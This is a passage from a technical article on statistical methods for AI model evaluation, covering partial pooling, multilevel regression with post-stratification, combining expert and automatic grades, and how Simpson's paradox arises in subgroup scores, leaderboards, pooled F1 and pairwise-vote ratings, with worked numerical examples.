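The researchers created the first two changes and gave Mandoline the labels that defined them, so its small errors there are unsurprising. MNLI is closer to a real deployment problem, because nobody knew exactly how the two sets differed. The rules used the tested model's predictions and uncertainty. Across eight models, the largest error was 5.9 points with Mandoline and 17.9 with classifier weights.

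The error depends heavily on the choice of rules. For a harder target, built from sentence pairs that share most of their words, one rule left an average error of 16.9 points and four sets of rules reduced it to 5.9. Adding the classifier's output as another rule reduced it to 0.6. Chen and colleagues needed the target's labels to measure these errors, so an evaluator with an unlabelled log can't tell whether the current rules leave an error of 17 points or 1.

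### Pulling small cells towards a prediction

Better weights don't help with a cell that has only a few results. Partial pooling combines the cell's own average with a prediction based on other cells, and relies more on the prediction when the cell is small. Empirical Bayes methods estimate from the data how far to trust each:

pooled score = [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × own average + [σ² / (τ² + σ²)] × prediction

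Here σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's own average, and τ² measures how far true scores typically lie from their predictions. To estimate τ², the evaluator squares the gap between each cell's average and its prediction, subtracts that cell's sampling variance, and averages the results over all cells. If this average is negative, the evaluator sets τ² to zero.

Suppose a model answers 10 of 20 Spanish questions correctly, and its results in other languages predict a score of 0.74. The sampling variance is 0.50 × 0.50 / 20 = 0.0125. If τ² is also 0.0125, predictions are typically off by about 11 points. The pooled score is then halfway between 0.50 and 0.74, at 0.62. With 400 Spanish questions and the same accuracy, the pooled score would be 0.51.

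*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the CLIP study, tested this approach on four small open-weight language models and 12 multiple-choice datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into subgroups by topic, task or text similarity. They then drew a small sample, estimated each model's accuracy in every subgroup, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset, repeating this 1,000 times. The predictions came from a regression on the model's identity, its confidence, the task and the text of the questions.

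On average, the mean squared error of the pooled estimates was 30 percent lower than that of the subgroups' own averages and 20 percent lower than that of the regression alone. In another experiment, every subgroup had the same number of questions. The table shows the median across datasets of each method's error divided by the error of the subgroup's own average.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Pooled estimate |
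|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression was already slightly worse than the simple average with 20 questions per subgroup and much worse with 50, but pooling still helped. But on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, pooled estimates had 1.6 times the error of simple averages, though both errors were very small.

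Pooling also has a drawback for safety evaluations, which are often meant to find the one group that a model serves badly. If the model's true score in Spanish is 0.50, pooling hides half of the shortfall. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their method minimises the average error over all subgroups, so it may not suit someone who cares about only a few of them. Their confidence intervals were about 20 percent narrower than the usual ones and mostly contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. However, that guarantee covers the average over subgroups, and a particular subgroup's interval can miss the true value much more often. A report should therefore show the unpooled score and the number of cases next to the pooled score.

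When a very small cell has a perfect score, its estimated variance σ² is zero, so pooling leaves the score at 1.00 even though this is where correction is most needed. Calculating the variance from the predicted score instead avoids this.

Evaluators can also check whether the model that supplies the predictions fits the data. Miller and colleagues compare how well the model and a simple estimate from each subgroup's own data predict held-out results. They advise going back to the subgroup's own results if the simple estimate predicts them clearly better and evaluators find no better model.

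### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Political scientists use a form of partial pooling called multilevel regression with post-stratification to estimate opinion in small regions from national surveys. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) traces the method to a 1997 paper by Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little. For an AI evaluation, the first step is to fit a regression to all the test results, with an effect for each language, topic and user group. The regression pulls effects based on little data towards zero. The second step is to predict a score for every cell, meaning each combination of language, topic and user group, and average the predictions, weighting each by its cell's share of deployment.

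The regression can estimate scores for cells that have no test cases. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on English coding, 0.60 on English health and 0.70 on Spanish coding, and the test has no Spanish health questions. The odds of a correct answer are 4, 1.5 and 2.33. If switching to Spanish lowers the odds by the same factor in both topics, the odds for Spanish health are 1.5 × 2.33 / 4 = 0.875, which corresponds to a score of 0.47.

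This replaces the missing overlap with an assumption. If the model knows little Spanish medical vocabulary, the true score could be much lower than 0.47, and no test result would show it. Survey researchers usually accept the risk. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) reports that predicting every population cell usually works better than using only the cells in the sample. But *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) cautions that the method does not solve every problem with small or even moderately sized surveys.

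*Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that the method also needs the share of the target population in every combination of variables, such as each pairing of language and topic. Separate totals for each variable are not enough. A deployment log can supply these shares if the evaluator labels each request on every variable, but this introduces the classification errors discussed earlier.

Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have applied the same family of regressions to AI benchmarks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. Their generalised linear mixed models estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together.

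Benchmark accuracy is the score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is the score on all questions like those in the set. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a simple average, with narrower confidence intervals, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two AI models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider population of questions.

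The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A set of models scored about 83 percent on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task. Their results varied more between questions on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. Adding new questions would therefore do more to make the table score precise than repeating the old ones.

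Generalised accuracy still measures accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. If users ask for different things, the evaluator has to reweight the predictions to match the deployment shares, as in the second step of multilevel regression with post-stratification.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Many cells are small because expert grading is expensive. Automatic graders can score every case, but their scores may be biased. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* introduces a method called LACE that uses the automatic scores only to correct for which cases the experts happened to grade:

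estimate = average expert label − β × (average automatic score on expert-graded cases − average automatic score on all cases)

Suppose experts grade a random 20 of 100 questions on a topic and mark 14 correct, an average of 0.70. An automatic grader gives an average of 0.80 on those 20 and 0.75 on all 100, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly easier than the full set. If the difference of 0.05 is weighted by β = 0.8, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.66. A grader that is too generous by the same amount on every question raises both averages equally, so the correction doesn't change. LACE estimates β separately for each part of the benchmark, and β falls towards zero where the automatic scores are only weakly related to correctness.

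The LACE researchers tested their method on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with three models and 50, 100 or 200 trusted labels. LACE's mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than with the trusted labels alone, compared with 2.6 times smaller for the best alternative. LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels. However, the automatic grader was Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than the three it graded. Evaluators of a new frontier model may have no grader with such an advantage, and LACE would reduce the error less if the grader's scores were less informative.

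The paper also derives a deployment-weighted version, which multiplies every case by its density ratio before taking the averages. The experiments did not test this version, and the proof assumes that the ratios are known and bounded. Estimating the ratios with a classifier would add an error that the proof doesn't cover.

LACE requires the expert-graded cases to be a random sample. Human raters often skip upsetting material or fail attention checks, and the people who sign up may differ from the system's users. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method for this situation. They prompt a language model to rate each answer as a person with given characteristics would, and use these persona ratings to help predict human ratings. The estimate has two parts:

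estimate = average predicted rating in deployment + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) in the test data

The weights correct for the different mix of cases and raters, and for the chance that a rater drops out. The differences in the second part average zero if the predictions are right, whatever the weights are. If the predictions are wrong but the weights are right, the second part measures how far off the predictions are in deployment and removes that error.

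In the three-category example, suppose the predictions are correct except that casual conversations get 0.85 when the true score is 0.90. The average prediction is then 0.77, which is 0.03 too low. With the correct weight of 3 for each casual conversation, the second part adds 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, bringing the estimate to the true score of 0.80. With an incorrect weight of 2, it adds only 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the estimate is 0.79. The remaining error of 0.01 is the shortfall in the weighted share of casual conversations (0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20) times the prediction error (0.05). Moderately good weights and predictions can therefore give a good estimate, but the estimate will be poor if both are poor.

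Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on fully synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the ratings used in place of human ones. DICES has 25 human ratings for each of 300 conversations. The researchers varied the mix of cases, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings. The table shows how often the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average.

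| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Human and persona ratings, no correction for sampling bias | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Two-part estimate, separate models for case mix and dropout | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Two-part estimate, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The uncorrected method in the second row is RePPI. The last two rows differ only in how they estimate the weights. Dividing one model's density ratio by another model's estimated response rate can produce extreme weights, and learning the combined weight in a single step reduces this problem. On PRISM, reweighting without predictions missed the true average by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the plain average missed it by 1.3 points.

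Even the best method fell short of 95 percent on the real human ratings. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content the same way in the test and in deployment. This is the assumption of stability within cells, applied to raters. If it fails, neither good predictions nor good weights can make up for it.

### Making subgroup estimates add up

If an evaluator pools each subgroup's score towards the overall score separately, the results may no longer average to the overall score. Suppose 80 percent of deployment requests are in English and 20 percent in Spanish. Model A answers 320 of 400 English questions and 10 of 20 Spanish ones correctly, so its deployment-weighted score is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.74. Pooling both groups towards 0.74, with τ² = 0.0125 as before, gives 0.798 for English and 0.62 for Spanish. Their weighted average is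 0.763, more than two points above the overall score. The Spanish score rose by 12 points and the English score fell by only 0.2, so the changes do not cancel.

Statisticians have the same problem when their estimates for small areas, such as counties, don't sum to the national total. They adjust the estimates to match the total and call this benchmarking, which is unrelated to AI benchmarks. The simplest method multiplies every estimate by the same factor, here 0.74/0.763. Another method changes each estimate in proportion to the group's share times the variance of its pooled score, so more uncertain estimates move further. That variance is τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²).

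| Group | Share | Own average | Pooled | Same factor | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.775 | 0.784 |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| Weighted average | | 0.740 | 0.763 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Multiplying the scores by a common factor lowers the English score by more than its standard error of 2 points, even though that score is based on 400 questions. Adjusting the scores according to their uncertainty changes the English score less and covers most of the difference by lowering the Spanish score, which is based on 20 questions.

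Both versions treat the overall score as correct, which is reasonable when it comes from a much larger sample than the subgroup scores, as national totals often do. Here, the overall score's standard error is 2.7 points, larger than the gap the adjustment closes, so the pooled scores could be closer to the truth. The evaluator could instead report 0.763 as the overall score. Multilevel regression with post-stratification works this way when every reported figure is an average of the same cell predictions. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) describes how to build any larger total from the cells.

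The mismatch can affect the choice between two models. Suppose model B answers 316 of the 400 English questions and 11 of the 20 Spanish ones correctly, for an overall score of 0.742, slightly above model A's 0.740. Its results on related tasks are weaker, so the regression predicts only 0.66 for both languages. Pooling gives model B 0.786 in English and 0.605 in Spanish. Model A then looks better in both languages but worse overall, which violates subgroup consistency. After the adjustment by uncertainty, model B scores 0.781 in English and 0.586 in Spanish, against 0.784 and 0.564 for model A. Model A now leads only in English, so the contradiction disappears. If the subgroups cover all of deployment without overlapping, and both models' subgroup scores average to their overall scores with the same shares, a model that leads in every subgroup must also lead overall.

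## How can a model do better in every subgroup and worse overall?

There is a two-line proof that a model ahead in every subgroup is also ahead overall when both overall scores average the subgroup scores with the same weights. Let models A and B score a₁ to a_K and b₁ to b_K in K subgroups with weights w₁ to w_K. Then

A's overall score − B's overall score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_K(a_K − b_K)

If A leads in every subgroup, every difference in brackets is positive. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the total is positive too.

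If two models are scored with the same subgroup weights, the overall lead is a weighted average of the subgroup leads, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A model that leads by 2 to 5 points in every subgroup then leads by 2 to 5 points overall, whatever the weights are. A model can therefore lead in every subgroup and trail overall only if the models get different weights or the overall score isn't an average of the published subgroup scores. The second can happen when subgroups overlap, even if all models get the same weights.

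### What counts as a reversal?

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, list the possible results of comparing two options in two groups and in the pooled data. Each of the three comparisons can go to either option or end in a tie, which gives 27 results. Only four meet their definition of the paradox. In those four, the same option does better in both groups but does worse or ties in the pooled data. Cases where each option does better in one group don't count, because any option that does better in the pooled data must then do worse in one of the groups, which is an ordinary result of averaging.

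The best-known example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in autumn 1973 admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, explain that women applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates. When the paper weights each department's acceptance rates by its total number of applicants, women have the higher average. This isn't a strict reversal, which would require women to do better in every department, because men did better in two of the departments shown. But the cause is the same, since the overall rates weight the departments differently for men and women.

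*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that about 2 percent of all possible tables with two options, two outcomes and two groups contain a reversal. Real evaluations aren't random tables, so reversals may be more or less common in them. The paper also discusses why reversals surprise people. According to the sure-thing principle, an option that helps in every case must help on average under any mix of cases. This restates the same-weights result, and people apply it without noticing that the two options faced different mixes.

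### A safer release with a higher harm rate

Suppose a developer measures how often requests lead to harm before and after releasing a new model. The harm rate falls both for agent tasks, in which the system takes actions on users' behalf, and for other requests, but users also start giving the system many more agent tasks.

| | Harm rate, old release | Harm rate, new release | Share of use, old | Share of use, new |
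|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.10% | 0.08% | 80% | 50% |
| Agent tasks | 2.0% | 1.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall | 0.48% | 0.79% | | |

The overall rate rises by 0.31 percentage points. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide such a change into two parts in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). One part multiplies the change in each cell's rate by the cell's average share, and the other multiplies the change in each cell's share by its average rate:

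- Behaviour: 0.65 × (0.08 − 0.10) + 0.35 × (1.5 − 2.0) = −0.188
- Mix: 0.09 × (0.50 − 0.80) + 1.75 × (0.50 − 0.20) = +0.498

The new model's behaviour lowered the rate by 0.188 points, and the shift towards agent tasks raised it by 0.498. Averaging the old and new task shares, as Kitagawa does, is a convention. The improvement in behaviour would lower the rate by 0.116 points with the old mix and 0.26 with the new mix, and 0.188 is halfway between the two.

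The behaviour part also depends on how finely the developer divides the cells. If users of the new release also chose riskier agent tasks, the agent cell's rate would include the effect of that change, and the model's behaviour would have improved by more than 0.188 points.

The right figure depends on the question. Someone staffing an incident team needs the overall rate, because a million requests now lead to 7,900 harmful outcomes instead of 4,800. The total could grow even faster than the rate if the number of requests also grew. If chat use stayed at 800,000 requests and agent tasks grew from 200,000 to 800,000, harmful outcomes would rise from 4,800 to 12,640.

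Someone deciding whether to return to the old release should compare both models on the same mix of requests. On today's mix, the old release would have a harm rate of 1.05 percent, so going back would raise the rate. This assumes users would keep sending the same requests. If they started using agent tasks only because the new model is better at them, going back would reverse part of the shift toward those tasks, and the higher overall rate is partly an effect of the release.

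The developer can't tell from Kitagawa's arithmetic what caused the shift, but could find out by giving the new release to a random half of users and comparing what the two halves ask for. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay similarly argue that in Simpson's paradox generally, the choice between pooled and separate figures can depend on the question or on outside information, even when the data and context are the same. They also prove that a reversal can appear and disappear repeatedly as data accumulate, so a developer watching a live dashboard may see the comparison flip more than once.

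### An axiom from poverty measurement

Economists had a related problem with national poverty statistics. In *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices* (1991), James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks considered a country whose regions have fixed populations. They argued that if poverty falls in one region and stays the same in the others, the national index should fall, because otherwise a successful local programme could look like a national failure. They called this axiom subgroup consistency.

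For an AI evaluation, the axiom means that if one subgroup's score improves and the others stay the same, the overall score must improve. Applying the axiom to one subgroup at a time shows that a model with better scores in every subgroup must also have a better overall score.

The axiom applies only when the group sizes stay the same. The two releases don't violate it, because agent tasks grew from 20 to 50 percent of use. If agent tasks are held at either 20 or 50 percent for both releases, the overall harm rate falls, as the axiom requires.

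Foster and Shorrocks also proved that, under some technical conditions, an index satisfies the axiom only if it is an average of individual contributions or an increasing function of such an average. Each person's contribution can depend on their own income and the poverty line, but not on anyone else's income. Several common AI scores don't meet this requirement because a case's influence on the total depends on the model's results on other cases.

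### Accuracy on attempted questions

Evaluators often leave out questions that a model refused, failed to finish or answered in an unreadable format, so each model's score has its own denominator. The table compares two models on the questions each one attempted.

| | Easy | Hard | All attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

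Model B leads on both easy and hard questions but trails by 33 points overall, because easy questions carry 90 percent of the weight in model A's score and only 20 percent in model B's. Nobody chose these weights, and the question totals don't reveal them, since both models attempted 100 questions. If easy and hard questions each counted for half, model B would lead by 67.5 percent to 60 percent.

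Suppose the full test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. The groups are then the same size for both models, so accuracy on attempted questions violates the Foster–Shorrocks axiom. Counting every skipped question as wrong would fix this. Model A would score 81 percent on easy questions, 3 percent on hard ones and 42 percent overall. Model B would score 19, 32 and 25.5 percent. Model A would then lead on easy questions and overall, which is consistent with the axiom. But a refusal would count the same as a wrong answer, which is a poor rule for a medical assistant that should sometimes decline to answer.

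The evaluator could instead keep accuracy on attempted questions and give both models the same subgroup weights. This removes the reversal, but each model still chose its own questions. Model B's 20 easy questions may be the easiest of the 100, in which case it wouldn't reach 95 percent on the other 80. The evaluator could also compare the models only on questions both attempted, but here that leaves at most 20 easy and 10 hard ones. Publishing the number of attempts in each subgroup lets readers see the weights behind whichever score the evaluator uses.

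### Leaderboards with missing categories

Similar problems arise when models have scores in different categories. Suppose a leaderboard weights chat at 0.25, coding at 0.25 and reasoning at 0.50. If a model has no score in a category, the leaderboard rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

| | Chat | Coding | Reasoning | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | Not reported | 0.75 |
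| Model B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Model B is ahead in both categories the models share, but its leaderboard score is 15 points lower because that score includes its weakest category. Model A would need to score more than 0.45 in reasoning to deserve first place, and the table doesn't show whether it would. The rule also rewards selective reporting, because omitting any category where a model scores below its own average raises its leaderboard score.

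Gaps like this are normal in public results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3 percent of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs.

Lin and Lin found a less obvious problem with weights intended to stop near-duplicate benchmarks from counting twice. Suppose a leaderboard has two almost identical maths tests and one coding test, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so that maths and coding count equally. If a model reports only one of the maths tests, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 makes maths a third of the model's score and coding two thirds. The balance between subjects therefore depends on which tests a model reports, even though the leaderboard published one set of weights.

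They solve this by calculating the weights from the benchmarks each model reports, so a model's only maths test would get the full 0.50. When they added copies of existing benchmarks and let models report different copies, this rule prevented the distortion. The rule predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks about as well as equal weighting did.

No choice of weights can make up for a category that a model skipped entirely. Lin and Lin instead estimate each model's ability by giving each benchmark a curve that relates ability to expected score. Because the curves account for difficulty, a model doesn't automatically gain by skipping a hard benchmark. However, the curves assume that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, so they can't reveal that a model is unusually weak in the category it skipped.

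### Pooled F1 scores

Accuracy is a poor measure when the cases of interest are rare. If 1 percent of messages are harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 99 percent accurate. Evaluators often use F1 instead, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × correctly flagged messages / (all flagged messages + all harmful messages)

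Suppose two detectors check the same messages, which include 100 harmful ones in English and 100 in Spanish.

| | Detector A | F1 of A | Detector B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Flags 100, 80 correctly | 0.80 | Flags 100, 81 correctly | 0.81 |
| Spanish | Flags 20, 18 correctly | 0.30 | Flags 400, 80 correctly | 0.32 |
| Pooled | Flags 120, 98 correctly | 0.61 | Flags 500, 161 correctly | 0.46 |

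Detector B has a higher F1 score in both languages but a much lower one in the pooled data. Both detectors classified the same messages, so pooled F1 violates the axiom.

The denominator of F1 includes the number of messages a detector flags, so the weight of each language in the pooled score depends on the detector. Spanish makes up 120/320, or 38 percent, of detector A's pooled score and 500/700, or 71 percent, of detector B's. Detector B flags so many Spanish messages that its pooled score gives more weight to the language in which both detectors do badly. Averaging the two F1 scores with equal weights gives 0.55 for detector A and 0.565 for detector B, which agrees with the subgroup results. Neither average determines which detector is preferable. In Spanish, detector B catches 62 more harmful messages and raises 318 more false alarms, and the evaluator has to decide whether the additional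 catches justify the additional false alarms.

Yuan and colleagues studied this difference between averaged and pooled scores at its most extreme, where every case is its own group. Accuracy is the same either way because each case adds exactly one to the denominator, but F1 changes, and so does BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. They proved that for yes-or-no decisions, averaging F1 over single cases ranks models by accuracy alone, given any of the usual values of the small constant that developers add to avoid dividing by zero. Training a model on F1 averaged this way can therefore remove the reason for choosing F1 over accuracy.

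They then trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. In 59 of 115 training steps on one dataset, averaged and pooled F1 moved in opposite directions. For BLEU in a translation task, this happened in 77 of 195 sampled steps. A model changes little from one step to the next, so random fluctuation probably explains many of these disagreements. The disagreements also aren't Simpson's reversals, because a higher average doesn't mean that every case improved. The proof holds for newer models too, but the counts come from small systems that are long out of date.

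### Ratings from pairwise votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, converts users' votes between two models' answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts from the difference between two ratings how likely each model is to win. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give the formula. Arena chooses the ratings that maximise the sum, over all votes, of

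(1 / frequency of this pair of models) × log(predicted probability of the observed winner)

The first factor stops frequently compared pairs from dominating the result, but it doesn't account for who voted on each pair. Suppose models A and B have each been compared with model C in 100 votes but never with each other.

| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| English votes | A wins 54 of 90 (60%) | B wins 7 of 10 (70%) |
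| Spanish votes | A wins 2 of 10 (20%) | B wins 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All votes | A wins 56 of 100 (56%) | B wins 34 of 100 (34%) |

The ratings of A and B depend only on how often each beats C, so model B rates higher on English votes and on Spanish votes, but model A rates higher on all votes together. The reversal happens because English speakers cast most of the votes on A and Spanish speakers cast most of the votes on B. Unequal group sizes can't explain it, since each language supplies 100 votes. Arena's correction changes nothing here because A is compared with C as often as B is.

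A model can't do better in every language and worse overall if every pair of models has the same total weight and the same mix of voters. Bradley–Terry then ranks the models in the order of their average win rates, and every model's average uses the same language weights. Haghtalab and colleagues write that Arena picks each pair without regard to the user's identity, which should keep the mixes similar for models that are on the platform at the same time. The mixes can differ more for models that join or leave as the user base changes, so a reversal is harder to rule out for them.

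Even with balanced votes, a rating can conflict with direct comparisons. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model preferred to every other model needn't be rated highest. If A beats each of B and C in 51 percent of votes, and B beats C in 90 percent, A wins both of its match-ups, but B has the higher average win rate (69.5 percent against 51) and the higher rating.

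Khalaf and colleagues discuss an alternative called a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to models so that a model drawn at random is at least as likely to win as to lose against any opponent. It has a property close to subgroup consistency: if the same lottery is maximal for two groups of voters, it is also maximal for any mixture of them. This requires the mixture to combine the groups in the same proportions for every pair of models, and the votes in the table above don't meet that condition. If raw votes are pooled, a lottery that is maximal in every group could therefore fail to be maximal overall.

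Pooled votes can also hide divisions among users. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two sets of users whose votes on six models add up to the same totals, so Bradley–Terry, or any other method that uses only those totals, gives both sets the same ranking. In one set, every user's favourite is among the top three models in that ranking. In the other, 40 percent of users rank the six models in exactly the reverse order, so the top three are their three least favourite.

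In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for such divisions in 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages, fitting separate rankings for languages, language families and tasks. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings. Grok-4, third overall, came last among voters in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. The researchers compare this to Simpson's paradox. Their results show that rankings differ between languages, but they don't report a pair of models in which one ranks higher in every language and lower overall.

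The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, even though ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 separate ratings. They then evaluated each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With so few votes, large differences between groups can arise by chance.

The paper also reports that most votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This can happen even when all users have the same tastes. If every user preferred one model 60 percent of the time, 80 percent of the votes would cancel. The paper also understates how well ratings distinguish models. When two models are 50 points apart, it gives the higher-rated one a 53 percent chance of winning, but the figure is 57 percent on the standard Elo scale, which the paper reports using.

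### A loss hidden by averaging

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) invoke Simpson's paradox in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, which studies whether training models to avoid gender bias affects other kinds of bias. They trained three small open-weight models this way and tested them on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a question may ask which of two people is a bad teacher without giving any relevant facts. The other half give enough information to identify the right person.

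Overall accuracy rose for every model and every kind of bias, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell for all three models. The table shows the changes for that topic in percentage points.

| | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

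Accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two halves, so this is not a Simpson's reversal, which would require accuracy to fall in both halves while the overall figure rose. By Kitagawa's method, changes within the two halves account for +6.80 points of Mistral's overall change, and the change in mix accounts for only −0.35. The overall change is mostly an average of a large gain in one half and a smaller loss in the other.

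The loss on ambiguous questions still matters because these questions test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it has no evidence, and a user who asks them gets no benefit from better answers to other questions. The loss may have occurred because training made the models more willing to name a person when the question concerns appearance. This would improve answers when the facts identify someone but worsen them when they don't.

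The denominators in the study also differ between models. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and the published percentages leave out those replies. It gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance before training and to 787 afterwards. If invalid answers count as wrong, accuracy on these questions fell from 85.3 to 77.7 percent, a loss of 7.6 points rather than 11. The same change increases the overall gain from 6.45 to 11 points.

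The same-weights result can also expose misprints. For Qwen's answers about transgender people before training, the paper reports an accuracy of 83.33 percent on ambiguous questions, 70.37 percent on the others and 83.33 percent overall. Qwen gave valid answers to all 432 questions of each type, so the two types count equally and the overall figure should be 76.85 percent. The reported overall figure would be right if accuracy on ambiguous questions had been 96.30 percent. In that case, the gain on those questions would be 0.7 points, not the 13.66 reported.

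## Why can subgroup and overall scores conflict when all models get the same weights?

Subgroup scores can contradict the overall score even when every model gets the same weights. This usually happens when the evaluator reweights the overall score by one variable, such as difficulty, but does not reweight the scores for subgroups defined by another, such as language. The overall score then reflects the target distribution, while the subgroup scores still reflect the test set.

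### Reweighting only the overall score

Suppose a test has 500 questions in English and 500 in Spanish, and 80 percent of the questions in each language are easy. Each model does equally well in both languages. In deployment, 70 percent of requests are hard, so the evaluator gives hard questions 70 percent of the weight in the overall score.

| | Easy | Hard | English, as collected | Spanish, as collected | Overall, reweighted |
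|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Model A leads by 4 points in each language, but model B leads by 11 points overall. This is consistent with the same-weights result, which applies only when the overall score is an average of the published subgroup scores. The overall score of 0.55 can't be such an average, because both subgroup scores are 0.80.

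If the subgroups cover all of deployment without overlapping, a model's overall score should lie between its lowest and highest subgroup scores, which a reader can quickly check. Here, both models' overall scores fall outside that range. Passing the check proves little when the subgroup scores are far apart, because many wrong overall scores would also fall between them.

If a share h of the questions is hard, model A's lead is 0.10 × (1 − h) − 0.20 × h = 0.10 − 0.30h. Model A therefore leads when less than a third of the questions are hard, and model B leads when more than a third are. The subgroup scores are calculated with 20 percent hard questions and the overall score with 70 percent, so model A leads on the subgroup scores and model B leads on the overall score. If one model were better on both easy and hard questions, partial reweighting would still distort the scores but wouldn't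 change which model leads.

Reweighting within each language removes the conflict. If 70 percent of requests are hard in both languages, model A scores 0.55 in each and model B scores 0.66. If 60 percent are hard in English and 80 percent in Spanish, model A scores 0.60 in English and 0.50 in Spanish, and model B scores 0.68 and 0.64. If half of requests are in each language, the overall scores are 0.55 for model A and 0.66 for model B in both cases.

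Reweighting makes the subgroup scores less precise, as it does an overall score. Only 100 of each language's 500 cases are hard, so the standard error of model A's score in each language rises from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

Using the same case weights for overall and subgroup scores makes them consistent, but doesn't ensure that they represent the deployment population. Suppose the 1,000 questions are split evenly between English and Spanish, with 50 hard ones in English and 150 in Spanish. To make hard questions 70 percent of the total weight, the evaluator gives each easy question a weight of 0.375 and each hard one 3.5. Hard questions then make up 51 percent of the English score and 80 percent of the Spanish one, and English counts for only 34 percent of the overall score. If deployment is half English and 70 percent hard in both languages, these weights misrepresent both the language mix and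 the share of hard questions within each language.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they weight patients to make treated and untreated groups comparable. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Subgroup Analysis* (2020) warns that balance in the whole sample does not guarantee balance within subgroups. It examined 16 relevant publications, of which half reported subgroup results and none reported how well the weights had balanced the subgroups. *Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata* (2026) recommends calculating the weights separately within each important subgroup and then rescaling them. For an AI evaluation, this means matching the difficulty mix within each language first and then weighting each language by its share of deployment.

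### What can totals alone establish?

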